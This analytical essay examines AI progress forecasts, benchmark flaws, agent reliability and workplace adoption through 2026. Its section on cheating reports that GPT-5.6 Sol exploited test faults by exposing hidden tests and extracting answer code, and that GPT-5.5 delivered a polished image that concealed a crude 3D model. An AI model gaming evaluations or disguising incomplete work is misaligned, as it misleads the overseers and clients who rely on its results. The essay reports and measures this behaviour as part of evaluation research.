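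Problems with known answers are easier to check than new theorems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then reportedly used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If Lean accepts a proof, readers don't have to trust its author, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. The shorter version would make the argument easier to study, but a blog report can't replace an examination by independent mathematicians.

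These results are good evidence against the view that AI can only repeat known mathematics. They are weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because computers can often check whether a proof is valid, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. METR's failed attempt to get useful test designs out of AI is probably better evidence about whether AI has the judgment that research requires.

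### What the forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. The group forecasts separate dates for several levels of AI, the lowest of which is the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this level from late 2029 to mid-2028.

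The group originally based that forecast on METR's horizons, but by August it had become dissatisfied with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to use R&D uplift in coding, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and extrapolate the growth of the remainder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 has an excess of 0.5, and three doublings of that excess would raise the uplift to 2, then 3, then 5.

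On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. The group changed its forecasts substantially because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

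They reason that if AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, the real world is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given acceleration this fast only about a 4 per cent chance. But the authors published the five-month estimate quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors. They call METR's report their biggest source, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from it had several plausible interpretations.

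Others became alarmed at the same time. Many were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent conclusions would be. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The article describes such near dates as an outlier and says that even in the AI safety community, most people think extreme risks are more likely a few years away. After reading the METR report, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

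Larger groups give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

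Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, has two questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on reading puzzles and school-level math, and learn to play an old video game. The harder one requires a longer and more adversarial Turing test, strong results on knowledge and programming tests, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, the community forecast August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one.

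The AI Impacts survey covers the most researchers but is older. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2047, and an even chance by 2116 that machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions assumed that science would continue without major disruption.

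| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Companies prefer AI researchers to the best human team | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | The same | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four mostly academic tests | None | August 2028 |
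| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | The same | 2116 |

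### Definitions and beliefs

The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can affect forecasts. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. The survey's dates for the two should therefore be almost the same, but they are 69 years apart. Perhaps respondents think of nurses and judges when they read "occupation", and of something a computer does when they read "task". Whatever the reason, the gap is of little use for predicting when AI will reach a particular level.

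The four-year gap between the forecasts on the two Metaculus questions is easier to explain, because one question's definition requires a robot, which makes it harder to meet.

AI Futures considers Top-Expert-Dominating AI about as likely as not before 2028, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a median of 2050 for a similar level of AI. Definitions can't explain the gap, because AI that can automate all white-collar work is very close to AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If anything, AI Futures sets the higher standard, since "top expert" refers to the very best people.

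The conditions attached to each forecast make a small difference. AI Futures' forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, whereas the institute's experts had to allow for one. But the institute's median leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Only 40 per cent of the experts' total probability falls before 2050, so their unconditional median is after 2050.

The experts also answered before METR's assessment came out. After that, Lifland moved his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher about three years earlier, but a similar change would still leave the institute's experts in the late 2040s. Most of the gap of twenty years or more therefore seems to come from different expectations about how AI will develop. AI Futures expects AI research to speed itself up enough to overcome the remaining weaknesses within months. The experts apparently expect either a weaker feedback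 loop or skills that take much longer to automate.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who join a project about imminent AI probably already expected it to come soon, while a broad panel includes experts who don't follow the newest models closely. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but benchmarks alone can't show by how much.

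### Why the trend might not last

Ord wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". In his essays on AI and computing power, he argues that much of the recent progress came from spending far more on reinforcement learning and on letting models work longer on each problem. Companies could increase both very quickly while they were a small part of total costs. Once they are a large part, further increases require larger budgets, and each new gain costs several times as much as the one before.

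A slowdown would delay later milestones more than earlier ones. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon after March 2026 took four months, and each later doubling took 25 per cent longer than the one before. The horizon would reach a work-month in September 2027, only four months later than without the slowdown. It would reach a work-year in March 2031, almost three years later than without the slowdown. Even if Ord is right about the slowdown, AI could therefore still reach the work-month milestone roughly on schedule.

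METR found that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. If that is right, better methods can make up for some of the rising cost. But if Imas and Garicano are right, progress should slow when budgets stop growing so quickly.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, says in the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mainly from text and don't build a good enough model of the physical world to predict the effects of their actions. On his view, a longer time horizon on software tasks isn't progress towards human-level intelligence.

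This year's mathematical results make it harder to claim that language models can't reason through long, unfamiliar problems. LeCun's objection is also weaker against AI Futures' nearest forecast, because an automated AI researcher would work with code and data and wouldn't need to understand the physical world the way a plumber does. It might invent the kind of AI that LeCun wants, but it would first need the judgment to choose promising ideas, and models were weakest at this in METR's newest tests.

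LeCun's argument is stronger for work in the physical world. In a 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that the time horizon for self-driving cars was doubling about every 20 months, roughly a third of the long-run rate for software.

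## Why can a system pass the test and fail at the job?

A test score is usually an average over self-contained tasks with clear instructions, but an employer needs AI to succeed nearly every time, often on work that nobody has fully specified. This difference probably explains most of the gap between test scores and reliability on the job. Some scores are also misleading because the answers were in the model's training data, the scoring contains errors, or the model cheated.

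### Known answers and faulty scoring

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, then writes a change without seeing the tests that will check it. The model solves the problem only if its change passes every test. The leading score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, but OpenAI, which had assembled the set, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

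AI companies train their models on many of the same public projects that the test uses. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and found that all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A programmer who knew the software well might have remembered it too. But a model can't have learned a company's private code this way, so the score overstates how well it would do on that code.

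The scoring had faults as well. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the full set. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name that the description didn't give. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If nobody could pass the faulty problems without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, only slightly above the leading score of 80.9.

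An AI model's score can be too low because the tests are faulty, or too high because the model has memorized the answers. A model that has memorized the original fix can also pass faulty tests that require details missing from the description. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory of the answers more than better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. That leaves 73 or 66 per cent of the tasks sound, so a model couldn't have reached 80.3 per cent by solving only those. Tasks with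 weak tests that accept incomplete fixes account for some of the excess, but they make up only 4 to 9 per cent of the benchmark. The models must also have passed some tasks whose instructions were misleading or left out something the tests required, by guessing well or remembering the answer.

Even by the engineers' count, broken tasks could explain at most 34 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 23 points reflected real progress on tasks that worked properly.

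A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model information and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the higher score and says the benchmark is saturated.

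The lower figure is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all of them can use the standard harness. The higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do with software that suits it. An employer might get either kind of result, depending on how well the software suits the work. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5 per cent, far below both figures.

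### Tidier tasks than real work

A computer can score a task only if someone has decided in advance what counts as success, and for much office work no one has. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR reported that agents still struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to search for relevant information.

OpenAI tried to make testing more like real work with GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks representative of their work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of these experts.

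In the same month, October 2025, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues published a very different result in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents complete freelance projects, and the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5 per cent of them. The index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and count a project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good.

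The two results probably differ mainly because the kind of work differs. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, animation, audio or architectural drawings, so the agent must operate professional software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. A model that can write an expert-quality report can still fail at this, for example by producing a badly modeled engagement ring. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* identifies this sort of computer use as the skill at which agents are still weakest.

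METR's time horizons poorly predict how well agents do on the same freelance projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, slightly longer than the median freelance project, but it completed only 4.2 per cent of the projects acceptably. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success didn't fall as projects got longer. Current models take minutes to finish some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe some music that a professional could transcribe quickly. Longer horizons on software tasks are therefore weak evidence about when AI will handle other kinds of work.

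The freelance projects are tidier than most jobs. Scale Labs left out work that required physical labor, direct contact with the client or long evaluation, and the projects cover only 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on the index and on GDPval to rise along with AI's practical usefulness. But they point out that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession, because every task arrives well defined. A designer has to find out what the client wants, and sometimes persuade the client to want something else. An agent that could ask the client questions might do better, though, than one working from a fixed brief.

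Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests newer models on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The best model passes 45.9 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which solves nearly every problem on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, passes 42.6 per cent, although its average score is 73.1. If a pass means full marks, Astra averaged about 53 per cent on the tasks it failed. It often completes a good part of a task, but a client can seldom use partly finished work, such as an incomplete tax return.

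### Two trials with programmers

Benchmarks leave out the person who works with the AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had an average of five years' experience with the mature projects they worked on. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

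Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of an hour, so the same model could complete many self-contained programming tasks and still slow these experts down. Both results can be true because METR bases its horizons on people who are new to a task, while these developers knew their own code. Mature projects also have standards that no task description fully lists. However, the trial was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent.

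The developers' mistake about their own speed may be the more lasting result. It is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people to estimate how much AI helps them, including surveys of Anthropic's staff.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out a slowdown. Taking 18 per cent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast.

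The true speedup was probably larger. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks that AI helps with most. METR thinks AI was more helpful by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

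### What an average hides

A long task can fail at any of its steps. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and an AI has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will complete the job 0.95^20 ≈ 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete the job 82 per cent of the time. To complete it 95 per cent of the time, the AI would need to get each step right about 99.7 per cent of the time.

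Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this arithmetic is too pessimistic when errors are easy to find and reverse. It is about right for errors that nobody notices until the end.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord turned this idea into a model of METR's data. If the chance of failure stays the same for every minute of human working time, success falls exponentially with the length of the task:

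p = 2^(−t/h)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the 50 per cent horizon, which acts like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. With a 16-hour horizon, the model predicts 80 per cent success on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 per cent on tasks of about 14 minutes.

METR estimates Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the 5 hours that Ord's formula predicts from a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours. The true gap may be larger, because 16 hours is only a lower bound. The model fails more often on shorter tasks than the formula predicts, so if it still succeeds half the time at 16 hours, its success rate must fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

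Two other common curves, the log-logistic and the Weibull, can match both of Mythos Preview's figures if its 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours. METR uses the log-logistic. The Weibull lets the failure rate rise or fall with the length of the task.

| Curve | 80 per cent horizon | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
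| Weibull | 3 hours 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

Nobody has measured the figures in the last column. METR has said it has too little data to estimate even 95 per cent horizons with confidence. The two lower rows differ by a factor of two, but Ord notes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that when the curves were fitted to METR's full data, the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. He therefore considers horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", although a lot of useful work needs such reliability.

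Ord also abandoned his assumption of a constant failure rate. The Weibull fits suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths can't establish this. If an agent had a low, constant failure rate on some tasks and a high, constant one on others, most of its successes on long tasks would come from the easier tasks. Its average failure rate would then seem to fall with task length, even though the agent never became less likely to fail during any single task.

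Running agents repeatedly on the same tasks helps test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, succeeding four times on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a similar four-hour task, so requiring four successes out of four should make the horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon became only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, that means agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of what Ord inferred. Zhao's own results point the same way for five leading models on METR's older tasks, but on the newer tasks they depend on how METR obtained the human times. They also assume that repeated runs are independent. The pattern might mean only that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

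For a company, whether a model gets the same result each time it tries a task matters more than the shape of the curve. When a model attempted one of METR's tasks several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83 per cent of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. The company can therefore learn which tasks the AI handles well and give it only those.

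Agents seem less consistent at customer service and general office tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models at Princeton University on two benchmarks, running each task five times. One benchmark had 165 tasks that involved searching the web and handling files. The other simulated an airline's customer service desk, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. They measured whether agents got the same results each time, whether small changes in wording or software caused failures, whether agents knew when they were likely to be wrong, and how serious their errors were.

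Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Agents coped well when a tool broke down, but many did worse when someone reworded a request. The newest models broke fewer rules and their stated confidence was more accurate, but on the general tasks they were no better than earlier models at identifying their own wrong answers. Results still varied when agents repeated the same task.

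The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. A model that solves the same task four times out of five scores only 0.36, though most customers would prefer it. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones. The score alone can't show whether AI is good enough for a particular job, because that also depends on how often it succeeds. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

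### Cheating on the test

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't give it a single time horizon. METR (2026) says a model cheats when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method to get a better result. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in this way.

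| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; far outside METR's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

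METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer, who wants software that works and doesn't just pass the tests. But this method may understate what the model could have done honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it doubts that the model was far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

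One of the freelance projects shows what cheating can look like at work. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought the work was good.

How often a model cheats depends on the instructions and the design of the test as well as on the model. A company could reduce cheating with better instructions and monitoring. But a model that learned to hide its cheating better would get a higher score without doing better work, and the cheating rate would appear to fall.

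### When unreliable AI is still useful

The people METR timed succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, so it would be unfair to demand 99 per cent success from AI and not from them. However, their success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed more than 20 per cent of 12-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 6 per cent or so. Perhaps people are better at recovering from mistakes, or perhaps the group included some very able people who did most of the long tasks.

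Employers also don't need AI to be reliable if they can check its work cheaply. Let the cost of having a person do a task be 1, the cost of running the AI a, the cost of checking its work c, and its chance of success p. If a person redoes every failed task from the beginning, the average cost is

a + c + (1 − p)

so using AI saves money whenever p is greater than a + c. If running the AI costs 2 per cent as much as a person and checking costs 10 per cent, AI that succeeds only half the time reduces the total cost by 38 per cent. At 90 per cent success, the saving is 78 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for the popularity of coding assistants, whose errors a programmer can catch before they do any harm.

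The calculation is much less favorable for the freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 had the best result in the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, producing acceptable work on 15.8 per cent of projects. The average project price was $633, so that success rate would save about $100 per project, assuming that success doesn't depend on price. The center capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. At that limit, it would cost more than it saved, even before anyone checked its work. It probably spent less on most projects, but a client would still have to reject about five out of six deliverables.

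The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every failure, and AI isn't yet good enough to do this alone. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human judges about older AI models' projects. The automated judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 per cent. Even if it had accepted every good project, about 65 per cent of those it accepted would have been bad. For Opus 4.8, the figure would have been about 56 per cent. Looking for faults in a 3D model takes the same skills as making one. The automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, though, so it would be useful for comparing them.

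Checking a system's work takes the least effort when a machine can do it with certainty, as with a mathematical proof in Lean. Using the system saves little effort when the checker has to repeat most of the work, as when a lawyer must reread every document to find out whether a summary missed something.

### Is the gap closing?

AI is becoming more reliable on tasks of any given length, but the ratio between the 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons has stayed about the same. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80 per cent horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50 per cent horizon every 207, a difference well within the margin of error. The 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter, and for Mythos Preview it is still about five times shorter.

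A fivefold gap takes about 2.4 doublings to close. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length nine or ten months after it reached 50 per cent. If they double every seven months, the delay would be about 17 months. The delay for 99 per cent success would be about two to three years at the faster rate, depending on which curve is right. These delays would be shorter if progress sped up, and longer if it slowed down or if improvements helped with difficult tasks more than with rare errors on easy ones. The Princeton results are some evidence that consistency, at least, needs separate work.

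The freelance projects show the fastest improvement, with the best result rising from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in about eight months. Part of the rise came from changes to the test setup. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models better software and added a second agent that criticized each draft. But Opus 4.8 had the same setup and scored only 8.3 per cent, so the changes can't explain why Fable 5 did almost twice as well.

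Percentages can't keep growing sixfold, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success, which rose a little more than sevenfold. If the odds kept rising that much every eight months, the best agent would do acceptable work on about 58 per cent of the projects by March 2027, 91 per cent by November 2027, and 99 per cent around August 2028. This trend is very uncertain because it is based on two results, and some of the remaining projects may need skills that improve more slowly.

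## Is white-collar work about to be automated?

AI probably won't automate most white-collar work by August 2027, the latest date Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave for it. Only about a quarter of US firms use AI, and most of those use it to help their staff rather than replace them. US unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026. But employers have cut back on hiring young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, perhaps partly because of AI.

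Forecasts about office work often treat four claims as one: that AI can do a task, that firms use it for that task, that a job disappears, and that total employment falls. A law firm may never buy a model that drafts contracts well. If it does, it may keep all its lawyers and take on more clients. If it dismisses some, they may find work elsewhere, leaving total employment unchanged. Test scores are evidence only about what AI can do, so forecasts about jobs need other evidence.

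### When automating tasks cuts jobs

A hypothetical firm has 100 accountants and spends 100 hours on each set of accounts. AI can do 60 per cent of the work, such as matching invoices to payments, but checking the results takes 10 hours, so a set of accounts now takes 50 hours. If clients want as many accounts as before, the firm needs only 50 accountants.

However, the accounts also cost less to produce, and a lower price may bring in more work. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, the number of accountants the firm needs is

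100 × h × p^(−e)

where h is the hours per set of accounts and p is the price, both as a fraction of what they were before AI. Here h is 0.5. If pay were the firm's only cost and it passed on all its savings, p would be 0.5 as well. But firms also pay for offices, software and the AI itself. If pay makes up 60 per cent of the price and the other costs don't change, halving the hours lowers the price by only 30 per cent, so p is 0.7.

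| Elasticity of demand | Accountants needed if pay is the only cost | Accountants needed if pay is 60 per cent of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 85 |
| 2 | 200 | 102 |

A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they become, so lower prices would probably do little to raise demand for that work, and AI would cut jobs. But many small businesses go without financial advice and might buy it at a lower price, in which case AI would mostly raise output. Even then, advice firms could stop hiring this year, while new clients might take several years to appear.

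The calculation also treats all accountants as interchangeable. If the automatable work is mostly junior work, the firm might keep every senior accountant and hire no graduates. A firm that adopts AI before its rivals can also take their clients, so it might add staff while the profession shrinks. This is a reason to be careful with surveys of individual firms. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of small businesses with growing revenue used AI frequently, compared with 29 per cent of those with flat revenue. But growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, and some of their growth may have come at other firms' expense.

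### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share that had rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). At the same pace, it would reach about 32 per cent in late August 2027. Adoption has been slightly faster than firms expected. Between December and May, 20 to 23 per cent told the bureau that they would be using AI six months later, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

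Changes in the survey's wording make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes to that question in September 2025, and around 30 per cent said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Most of that apparent rise came from the change in question. By October, the figure for these large firms was about 41 per cent.

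The bureau changed the question again on 19 October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next survey, the share of firms that didn't know whether they used it rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, and the share that said yes fell slightly to 24.2 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has shown that the new name caused these changes, but the small fall in yes answers is poor evidence that adoption has stalled.

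Other surveys give very different figures because they measure different things. The Census Bureau counts a three-person shop and a multinational as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the bureau, shows that 18 per cent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September, though its data seem to cover only customers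 of the payments company Ramp.

How much people use AI matters more for the forecasts than how many have tried it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. An OECD report based on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults found that in most large economies, 60 to 75 per cent of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 per cent use it daily for work (reported in Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026).

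Use within firms is also narrow. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in at most three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Two thirds use it only to assist people with their tasks. Only 2 per cent of firms reported that AI had led them to reduce employment, but firms that used AI in more functions, and spent more on it, were more likely to have done so. That share may therefore rise as firms expand their use of AI.

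AI agents are changing how companies work, especially large ones. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 per cent of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent. "Scaling" can mean anything from one department to the whole company. Nearly a third of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

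Existing users are also giving AI harder work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the company's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026. Total requests per user rose only 1.4-fold, so much of the increase came from people switching to stronger models. Across 19 kinds of department, OpenAI found a correlation of 0.34 between a department's gains on the GDPval benchmark and its growth in use. Better scores do seem to lead to more use, but they account for only about 12 per cent (0.34 squared) of the variation in growth, so other factors matter much more.

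### More code, but not much more software

AI has raised output most clearly in programming. In a study of 802 developers, He et al. found that they produced 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) with AI. But a pull request can change one line or a thousand, and many never reach a customer.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't increase to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. If users don't want the extra programs, producing them more cheaply creates little value, and a software company in that position would be more likely to cut staff than expand.

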